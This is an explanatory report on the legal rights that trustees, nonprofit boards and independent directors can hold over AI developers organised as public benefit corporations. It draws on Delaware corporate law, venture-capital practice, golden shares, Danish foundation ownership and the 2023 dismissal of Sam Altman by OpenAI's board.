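# Governance rights of trustees and independent directors in AI companies with public-benefit structures

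## The rights an overseer can hold over a company's board

Some companies that develop advanced AI have legally bound themselves to weigh a public purpose against profit, and have given people outside management a formal say over their boards of directors. These overseers may be a group of trustees, the board of a nonprofit or an independent director, and their job is to hold the company to its stated purpose. Their power depends on which legal rights they hold and which document contains those rights. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the idea furthest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. The financial stakes are also high, as Anthropic is set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After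 Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

### What a board does and whom it serves

A corporation's board of directors sits between the stockholders, who own the company, and the managers, who run it day to day. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes a start-up board's work as hiring and firing senior managers, approving pay and budgets, and guiding long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. A director cannot order any of this alone, since normally more than half of the directors must attend a meeting and a majority of those present decides.

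Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in their interest. It covers care (learning the relevant facts before deciding) and loyalty (keeping private interests out of the decision). Directors of an ordinary company must seek to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, and may weigh anyone else's interests only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). An ordinary board can therefore pay for safety testing because a disaster would ruin the business, but it has a much weaker legal justification for delaying a profitable product solely to protect the public from a risk.

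Stockholders choose the directors, usually once a year. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. A company can change the number of votes per share in its charter, the certificate of incorporation that creates its share classes and sets out their rights. The charter can also give the holders of one class of shares the sole right to fill particular board seats, and every appointment right described below depends on such a provision.

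Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, but if one class elects a director, only that class votes on removal without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors cannot remove one another, so a chief executive who wants to remove an overseer's director cannot have the rest of the board vote that person out. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* recounts a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because it conflicted with the removal statute.

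### What a public benefit corporation changes

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit or benefits named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

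The statute assigns no weights to these interests. Directors satisfy their duty to balance them if they know the relevant facts, have no conflict of interest and do not make a decision that every sensible person would reject. This lenient standard protects a board that gives up revenue for safety about as well as one that considers safety, records the discussion in its minutes and then chooses the revenue.

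A ruling of July 29, 2026 gave a first indication of how far this latitude extends. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. At an ordinary company, directors selling control must follow a process reasonably designed to get the best price. The Court of Chancery held in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that this rule cannot apply to PBC directors because it contradicts their duty to balance. But Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) points out that the directors won because the stockholders who sued never alleged a failure to balance, so no one had to show that the board had balanced well.

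The PBC form gives the people affected by a company's conduct very little they can use. They have no vote, and directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less, can sue over the balancing. The company must report on its progress toward the public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless it chooses to publish the report or its charter or bylaws require it to. A PBC can therefore have a duty to the public that only its stockholders can enforce. Anthropic and OpenAI added overseers, which the PBC form does not require.

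### Five rights, from weakest to strongest

A notice right entitles its holder to hear of a specified action before the company takes it. The holder can then object, warn others or use any other right it has, but the notice right alone does not let it stop the action. The right's value depends on which actions require notice and how far in advance the company must give it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the Trust, describe a right to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect Anthropic's business or organization.

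An information right lets its holder request documents and briefings or receive them on a schedule. It covers more than a notice right, which applies only to listed actions, but the holder has to know enough to ask. The right also tends to have exceptions. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but the company may withhold material to protect confidential customer information, among other reasons, or where the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit.

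A consultation right requires a company's directors to hear the holder before they decide, but they may then do exactly what they had planned. Overseers can also have a duty to consult the company. Anthropic's trustees, for example, must consult its directors and chief executive before appointing new trustees. Looser language is easy to mistake for a consultation right. Anthropic's post about the trustee Tino Cuéllar describes the Trust as "advising the Board and leadership", but such a description does not by itself oblige a board to seek the advice or wait for it.

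A consent right, or veto, lets its holder block an action by refusing or not responding, because the company cannot lawfully go ahead without the holder's consent. MPower's lenders obtained a typical list of these rights in their rescue contract, covering new stock, further debt, mergers, charter changes, the size of the board, the hiring and firing of managers, and any bankruptcy filing. A veto covers only the listed actions, and the holder cannot use it to make the company do something, such as run a safety test.

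An appointment right is the power to elect directors and, usually, to remove and replace them at short notice. The Trust has this power through Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which carries no claim on Anthropic's money. If the right covers a majority of seats, it gives the holder influence over everything the board decides, including matters that a list of veto rights would miss, which is why it ranks above the veto. The Trust began with one seat in five, which gives an appointee a say in the board's decisions but not control over them. In both cases the overseer's influence is indirect, because directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever elected them, and the overseer has no right to dictate their votes.

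### Where a right can sit

The same right can be nearly permanent or nearly worthless depending on the document that contains it.

| Document | Who can change it | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | The board proposes and a majority of the voting stock approves; a share class that would lose special rights also votes separately | Anyone, since the company files it with the state |
| Bylaws | Stockholders, and the board too if the charter allows | Stockholders; the public once the company lists its shares |
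| Contract | The parties to it | The parties, unless they publish it or a stock listing forces it out |
| Trust agreement | Whomever the agreement names | The trustees and the company, unless they publish it |
| Company policy | Management or the board, alone | Whomever the company chooses |

An overseer's rights are best protected in the charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the holders of a share class vote separately on any amendment that would damage the class's special rights, even if the charter doesn't give them a vote. An overseer who owns a whole class can therefore block any such amendment. Drafters can still include an override that allows the overseer's rights to be changed or ended without its agreement. Morley and colleagues built one into the Trust, which a large enough supermajority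 of stockholders can use.

The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter forbids any bylaw that conflicts with the company's charter or with state law. A judge struck down a Nutrisystem bylaw that required a supermajority of stockholders to remove a director, because the statute sets the threshold at a simple majority, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017). An overseer therefore could not rely on a similar bylaw to keep its directors in place.

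Contracts are harder for one side to change alone, but they are usually private, at least until the company sells shares to the public. The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing contain a 12% cap on Amazon's stake and a term that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

Trust agreements have been the hardest documents for outsiders to see. On October 7, 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, could go through Anthropic's charter line by line but could not read the trust agreement, the voting agreement or the investors' rights agreement. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, had the same limitation and concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust was probably set out in the document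 outsiders could not read. The Trust's rights are spread across several documents. Its election and notice rights are in the charter, its right to information is in a contract, and the trustees' duty to consult is in the trust documents.

### An invented case: ten days to a model transfer

Suppose a developer's seven directors vote five to two on March 1 to give a partner company a copy of the developer's most powerful model on March 11. This is a plausible situation, since according to loops, Anthropic must tell the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. A model is a very large file, and once a partner has a copy, nobody can be sure of getting it back, so an overseer would need to act before March 11.

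An overseer with only a notice right gets a letter on March 1. On March 2 it can write to all seven directors, call the two who voted no and, if no confidentiality agreement prevents it, alert a regulator or the press. It has no right to see the contract or the safety tests. If the other five directors don't change their votes, the company transfers the model on March 11 without violating the overseer's right.

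An information right would let the overseer write a better-informed letter. It would ask for the partner's security audit, receive most of it on March 6, and be able to object that outside contractors have access to the machines that will store the model. A consultation right would require the board to hear that objection before the vote, but two of the five directors would still have to change their minds for it to succeed.

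An overseer that receives notice and can elect and remove four of the seven directors could cancel the transfer even if two of its four voted for it. Delaware allows stockholders to act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so an overseer that holds the whole share class can replace those two directors on March 2 without a stockholder meeting. It needs two qualified people willing to join a board in a crisis at a day's notice. The two new directors and the overseer's other two must then hold a proper board meeting, because directors can act without one only if all of them agree, and the other three will not. Four of the seven directors make a quorum, and their four votes can cancel the transfer, perhaps on March 8. If one of the four misses the meeting and the other three directors stay away, the board lacks a quorum and cannot decide. The new directors must also inform themselves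 and weigh the competing interests, as any director must, and they may conclude that the transfer is a good idea. An overseer that elected only three directors could replace all three and still be outvoted.

Much of the value of a removal right probably comes before anyone uses it, because directors who know they can lose their seats have a reason to consult the overseer before they vote.

An overseer with a consent right over model transfers can block the March 2 transfer by withholding its signature. If the directors proceed anyway, the overseer can ask the Court of Chancery to stop them. The veto may no longer apply, however, if the directors redesign the deal so that the partner runs the model on the developer's own servers, whereas a board majority could vote down that version too. Where the veto is written matters just as much. A veto in the charter, attached to the overseer's own share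 class, would normally survive any vote the seven directors could take, but if it were only in a company policy, the five who want the transfer could repeal it on March 2 and send the model on schedule.

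## What ordinary corporate law gives investors and independent directors

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, were negotiating vetoes, board seats and access to records long before oversight of AI developers became a concern. Fan and Nguyen explain that a board seat is one way to reduce the risk of investing in a start-up. The firms also receive preferred stock, which pays out before common stock when the company is sold or closes, and many of their special rights are attached to those shares. Lawyers widely use model documents from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, as a starting point for drafting these rights, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*.

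### Vetoes over listed actions

Investors usually get vetoes through protective provisions, clauses that bar a company from taking any listed action until the holders of a chosen percentage of the preferred stock consent. The list in the September 2023 text of NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* includes most of what MPower's lenders obtained in their rescue contract, such as vetoes over mergers, new stock and further debt, and adds dividends and stock buybacks. Nearly all of these provisions protect the investors' money, but one optional entry covers a risk specific to one technology, the issue of cryptocurrency tokens. A drafter could add the release of an AI model in the same way.

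The veto applies only while a minimum number of preferred shares is outstanding. It normally ends when the company goes public, because the preferred stock then converts into common stock.

Courts also read these clauses narrowly. Business Law Today warns drafters that a court will not presume or imply special rights that the charter does not clearly express. In *SBTS v. NRC Group* (2019), a company reorganized under a new holding company through a merger that converted an investor's preferred stock into the holding company's common stock. The Court of Chancery found that the investor's protective provisions did not apply to the merger. The NVCA form therefore forbids the listed actions "directly or indirectly", whether by amendment, merger, conversion or another route. An overseer whose rights depend on a special share class needs similar wording, or a merger could remove the class without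 a vote to abolish it.

The form also has optional wording that makes any action taken without consent void from the start. The NVCA added it because of a 2010 case in which a company issued promissory notes in breach of an investor's veto. The judge left the notes in place, reasoning that money could compensate the investor and that cancelling the notes might bankrupt the company. An overseer with no financial stake could argue more easily that money would not compensate it, but with the optional wording it might not have to make that argument.

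Drafters can give the veto to directors instead of stockholders. The NVCA form does this for some actions, which need approval from a board majority that includes directors elected by the preferred stockholders. The form describes this as a compromise because directors keep their usual duties, while a stockholder can generally refuse consent out of self-interest. An overseer with a stockholder veto over model releases could block a release because it feared harm to the public, subject to any duties its governing documents impose. A director elected by the overseer would have to weigh that harm against the stockholders' financial interests.

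The form protects investors' board seats as well as their vetoes. If the preferred stockholders fail to fill one of their seats, it stays empty until they do, and the other directors cannot fill it themselves.

### Why the document matters: the Moelis case

Many companies used to put investors' vetoes in a private contract instead of the charter. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, in 2014, one day before it first sold shares to the public, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Court of Chancery Imposes Limits on Internal Governance Arrangements* (2024). InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) reports that he had 96.8% of the voting power, so he could presumably have put the same terms in the charter before the sale.

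The contract required the founder's consent for 18 categories of action. It also limited the board's power to choose its own size and members and gave the founder's representatives a place on every committee. A pension fund shareholder sued in 2023, and in February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery struck down most of these terms. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Chancery’s Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists*, the court held that only a charter amendment could constrain the board's judgment in this way. Laster distinguished the agreement from ordinary commercial contracts, such as a loan that forbids further borrowing, because its purpose was to change who governed the company.

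The decision threatened many existing agreements. The NVCA revised its forms within two months. It moved investors' right to have their directors on board committees from the contract to the charter, and it made several of the company's contractual promises subject to the board's fiduciary duties.

Delaware's legislature then largely restored the old practice. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions. The contract can also require approval from "1 or more persons or bodies" before the company acts, according to the text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. The approver apparently does not have to be the stockholder who signs the contract. An AI company could therefore promise an investor that it will not release a model until an outside safety panel approves, even if the panel owns no shares. However,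 the investor and the company might later agree to cancel the promise.

The amendment took effect on August 1, 2024 and did not apply to the pending Moelis appeal, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. On January 20, 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the fund had sued too late. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the result turned on whether the terms were void or voidable. A stockholder can challenge void terms at any time because they can never take effect, but voidable terms operate until someone successfully challenges them, and a court can reject a challenge that comes after unreasonable delay. The Supreme Court held that the terms were voidable because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The fund had waited nine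 years to sue, so the court did not decide whether Laster was right about section 141(a). The reversal also erased a $6 million award to the fund's lawyers (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred*, 2026).

A contractual veto is much safer than it was in early 2024, but it still ranks below the charter. Section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable against the company if the term conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful if included in it. An overseer that relies on a contract must therefore watch for conflicting charter amendments, which it may be unable to stop unless it has a vote on them. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they perform such a contract, so a stockholder can challenge how they carry it out.

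A Delaware company's charter cannot adopt a private agreement wholesale. In *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned that this would undermine the charter's public nature and let the parties change it without following the statutory amendment procedure. A charter can make a right depend on outside facts, such as whether a model passes a test, but the right itself must appear in the charter's text.

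### Information, observers and advice

NVCA's standard contract covering investors' access to information is the investors' rights agreement (IRA). Under its *Model IRA* (2025), each "major investor", meaning one whose holding exceeds a negotiated threshold, gets annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days and the approved budget. A major investor may also, at its own expense, visit the company, examine its books and question its officers to monitor the investment. The company need not create new documents for the investor and can withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential.

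An AI overseer that copied these clauses would learn a good deal about the company's finances but perhaps very little about its models. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help with something like building a weapon, and a company would probably call the results confidential. The contract also would not oblige the company to run such tests. The investor must keep what it learns secret, except where the law requires disclosure, and use it only to monitor or make decisions about its investment. An overseer bound by the same clause would risk breaching the contract if it took a safety concern to the press.

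Some investors can also send a board observer, who attends meetings and receives the same papers as the directors but has no vote. Companies usually grant this only to important investors with no director of their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ask a MoFo*. Observers don't owe the company the fiduciary duties of a board member, and the company can exclude them to protect legal advice or trade secrets. The NVCA wording also allows exclusion for conflicts of interest and competitive harm. An observer may therefore have to leave when the directors discuss an unreleased model.

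Venture investors have consultation rights partly because of pension law. When a pension plan invests in a venture fund, the fund can avoid strict federal rules on handling pension money if it has contractual rights to influence the management of most of its companies. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) provides those rights by allowing an investor without a representative on the board to advise managers on significant business issues, meet with them regularly about the annual operating plan, and address the board about its concerns.

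All of these contractual rights normally end at the IPO. The NVCA explains that a listed company can give investors only the information it files publicly, since private briefings would give some stockholders an advantage over others. This is less of a concern with an overseer that does not trade the stock, but its information contract must expressly state that it continues after the listing.

### What directors can see that stockholders cannot

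Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also gives stockholders and directors rights to records, whatever their contracts provide. Stockholders had increasingly used the section to obtain executives' emails before suing, but amendments signed in March 2025 limited stockholders mainly to a fixed list of formal documents.

| | Stockholder | Director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purpose | One reasonably related to an interest as a stockholder, which the written demand must describe with reasonable particularity | One reasonably related to the position of director |
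| Who must prove the purpose | The stockholder, for most records | The company must prove that the purpose is improper |
| Records normally available | Charter, bylaws, board minutes and papers, recent financial statements, directors' independence questionnaires and contracts made under section 122(18) | The records that other directors can see, usually including legal advice to the board |
| Records beyond those | Substitutes where key formal records are missing, or specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential | Few limits, unless the director's interests openly conflict with the company's or a special committee is handling the matter |

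This difference could determine whether an AI overseer can get a safety report that management never sent to the board. The report is not among the records a stockholder can inspect, but a director could ask for it on the ground that the board needs it to supervise the company. An overseer that can elect even one director therefore gains someone with far better access to company records than it has as a stockholder.

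It is less certain whether that director can share the confidential information with the investor or overseer that elected them. In *Hyde Park Venture Partners v. FairXchange* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that a venture fund was entitled to confidential information, including legal advice, that the company had shared with the fund's director. That director was a partner in the fund, and everyone involved knew it. The argument would be weaker for a director who does not work for the overseer that elected them, so a careful drafter would put the permission to share in writing.

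Stockholders can also waive their inspection rights by contract. NVCA's 2025 contract includes a waiver of section 220 that lasts until the IPO, and its drafters warn that the waiver will not work if it appears only in the charter or bylaws. An overseer that holds shares should therefore check what it has signed, because strong charter rights would not restore an inspection right it had waived by contract.

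### The duty to monitor

Directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about the company's legal compliance. Delaware's Court of Chancery described this duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors and related claims. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no effort to set up such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

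For two decades stockholders almost never won these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular reports on the subject and no set time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Management's ordinary compliance with food regulations did not help the directors, because it was not monitoring by the board. Boeing's directors later faced a similar claim over two crashes that killed 346 people, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

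The reasoning in *Marchand* would readily apply to a company whose main product is a powerful AI model. A board that never received a report on the model's safety would be vulnerable to a claim, and a director could cite the case when asking for regular reports. But the duty requires only a good-faith effort, so a board that receives the reports and makes a bad decision is usually not liable. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the duty from lawbreaking to business risks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter its customers' networks, partly because the stockholders did not show that the company had broken any law. A claim over a dangerous but lawful model release could well fail for the same reason.

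### What stock exchanges mean by "independent"

The two main American exchanges, Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, though a newly listed company has a year to comply. The audit committee, which supervises the accounts, needs at least three members, all of them independent. Independent directors must also control executive pay and the choice of board candidates, and they must meet regularly without management. Nasdaq exempts a company from most of these rules, but not the audit committee requirements, if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. This exemption matters to Anthropic's listing.

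Independence here means independence from the company and its managers. A director is not independent if they worked for the company in the previous three years, or received more than $120,000 from it in any 12 months of that period, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. Large business dealings and close family ties can also disqualify someone, and the board must decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Owning stock does not by itself disqualify a director. A venture capitalist whose fund stands to make billions from a fast product launch can therefore qualify as independent. Such a director may be excellent at resisting an overpaid chief executive but still have a strong financial reason to favor the launch. The trustees of Anthropic's Trust meet a different requirement, which is to have no financial stake in the company.

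Neither exchange requires a committee on the safety of a company's products. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. This would make safety a permanent part of the board's work, but the committee's members would still answer to whoever elects them.

### Golden shares

Venture investors can let most of their rights end at the IPO because they can then sell their shares. An overseer with a public purpose needs rights that last. The best-known precedent is the golden share, a single share that carries a veto over a few specified changes and usually few or no economic rights. The British government created many of them when it sold state companies in the 1980s. It still holds one in the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which cannot change the limits on foreign ownership in its articles without the government's consent.

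A narrow veto may be easier to defend than a broad one. In 2002 and 2003 the European Court of Justice struck down several governments' golden shares because they discouraged investment from other member states. It upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies, which let the government object only within fixed time limits and on grounds that a court could review.

The United States took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share requires the company to get consent from the president or a designee before it moves its headquarters, transfers jobs abroad or closes certain plants early, among other actions. In September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration threatened to use this power, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The government stopped the plan without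 formally casting a veto. A right to remove directors can similarly influence directors who know it exists, even if no one uses it.

Reuters is a closer parallel to Anthropic because trustees, rather than a government, held the power. When the news agency listed in 1984, it created a Founders Share that let its trustees outvote all other stockholders if anyone tried to take control and threaten its editorial independence. Reuters's principles also effectively limited any one owner to 15%. But in 2007 the trustees agreed to a takeover that would give the Thomson family's holding company about 53% of the combined business, because they concluded that the deal would strengthen Reuters and that the new owner would respect the principles. The share had protected Reuters from buyers for more than 20 years, but that protection depended on how the trustees chose to use it.

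### Companies that foundations own

A foundation can hold a controlling stake instead of a single share. This is common in Denmark, where founders have given control of their companies to nonprofit foundations that have no owners and cannot easily give that control away. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the capital of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk but about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry ten times as many votes as those sold to the public. The Carlsberg Foundation has about 30% of the brewer's capital and roughly three quarters of its votes. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's directors, who are academics, and so indirectly decides who controls the brewer.

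These foundations do use their votes. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how quickly and extensively to renew the board. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board the next month. The departing directors had met every ordinary test of independence, but they could not stay against the wishes of the shareholder with most of the votes.

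Most of the evidence suggests that foundation-owned companies do well, although economists might expect otherwise because nobody in charge of the foundation gets rich if the company succeeds. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange and found that those with foundation owners performed at least as well as the others. Danish research by Thomsen and colleagues also found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and last much longer. By one widely cited estimate, about 60% survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

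The survival figures probably overstate how much foundation ownership helps companies survive. Founders tend to give away companies that have already succeeded, and those companies would have had better odds of survival under any owner.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) avoids part of this problem by comparing foundation-owned companies with one another. The study followed 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and scored the separation between each foundation's board and the company's management, using measures such as the overlap in membership between the foundation's and company's boards. Companies with more separation were more profitable. The paper suggests that distance lets a foundation's board judge the company as an outside owner would, by its profits.

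These studies offer some reassurance that an overseer without a financial stake will not ruin a company. They are weaker evidence that such an overseer will make a company give up profit for the public's sake, because they measured returns, survival and stability rather than loyalty to a public purpose. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, Danish foundations also own a large part of the company's capital, depend on its dividends for income and answer to a state regulator that can remove their directors for misconduct. These differences may explain the foundations' success.

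American founders have rarely been able to copy the model. Since 1969, federal tax law has generally limited a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock. In 2018, Congress added an exception for foundations that own all of a company's voting stock, if the company gives all its profits to charity and other conditions are met. The exception suits the food company Newman's Own, but not an AI developer that needs billions of dollars from investors.

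## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2019 to 2024

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought independent oversight after Google bought it in 2014. According to The Verge, its founders suggested giving it the same legal structure as a nonprofit because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward making DeepMind independent. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which cites a biography by Sebastian Mallaby.

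Google ended the talks in 2021. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla. As the owner, Google could refuse, and the founders apparently had no right to make it agree. OpenAI's leaders wrote their rules before their largest investor invested any money.

### The 2019 design

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its board later concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it needed, and in March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a partnership in which investors and employees could earn a return only up to a fixed limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment, and anything above it would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company.

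The nonprofit controlled the partnership through OpenAI GP LLC, a company it wholly owned. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner, the partner that runs the business, and it also managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*). The nonprofit's own directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive, which gave the nonprofit more power than an appointment right alone.

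The company's duties also differed from those of a PBC, whose directors must balance the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. Under OpenAI's operating agreement, the duty to its mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter about the company's later restructuring. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans, benefits all of humanity. The agreement also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

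Two more rules dealt with financial conflicts. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. These rules were nearly the reverse of the stock exchanges' test of independence, which disqualifies employees but lets directors own stock. OpenAI's rule allowed a chief executive without equity to vote on such decisions, and Altman sat on the board with no financial interest in the company.

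OpenAI's board chose its own members. According to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from November 2023, the bylaws let a majority of the directors add or remove members. Unlike the directors of an ordinary corporation, OpenAI's outside directors could therefore vote a chief executive off the board, but the chief executive and a few allies could also remove them.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. Microsoft's influence seems to have come mainly from money and contracts. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* quotes a court filing by lawyers for Elon Musk, a co-founder who sued OpenAI in 2024. They wrote that Microsoft had told Altman the company needed $100 million in revenue to secure the next $10 billion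 of investment. They also described a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits, along with rights to all of its intellectual property except AGI, and gave the nonprofit 2% of profits until outside investors had received $261 billion. Musk's lawyers had an interest in making the deal look bad, but the terms they listed are specific.

The nonprofit's board had one way to limit Microsoft's rights. It decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Microsoft's license would not cover AGI systems.

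### Three against three

The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019, three of whom worked for OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six. Three were co-founders: Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

Removing a director took four votes, so the three outsiders could not remove Altman unless a co-founder joined them. A fourth outsider would have given them a majority. If one of the three had left without being replaced, the co-founders would have had the majority and could have removed the other two.

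That year, the board considered adding an AI safety expert, with candidates including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, but could not agree on anyone. Toner testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background. Altman also wanted to contribute several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician the board hoped to bring back as a director. Toner said Altman dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected.

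In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down, because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, had become too large a conflict of interest. Toner replied that the board had agreed to exclude only people closely involved with companies training rival models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason: D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner came to believe the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise the company more actively.

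Toner's own seat was in question by October, after she published a report that Sutskever recalled as criticizing OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). After he discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, they asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he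 "would just find a way to make them disappear".

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman, the board's chairman, who was not at the meeting. They kept him as the company's president, but he quit the same day. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only executive who knew of the dismissal in advance.

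By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to reverse its decision, and Fan and Nguyen cite reports that the directors already wanted Altman and Brockman back. A merger with Anthropic also came up after the dismissal. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about it. The idea had some basis in OpenAI's rules, since the company had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, even if investors lost their returns.

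On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

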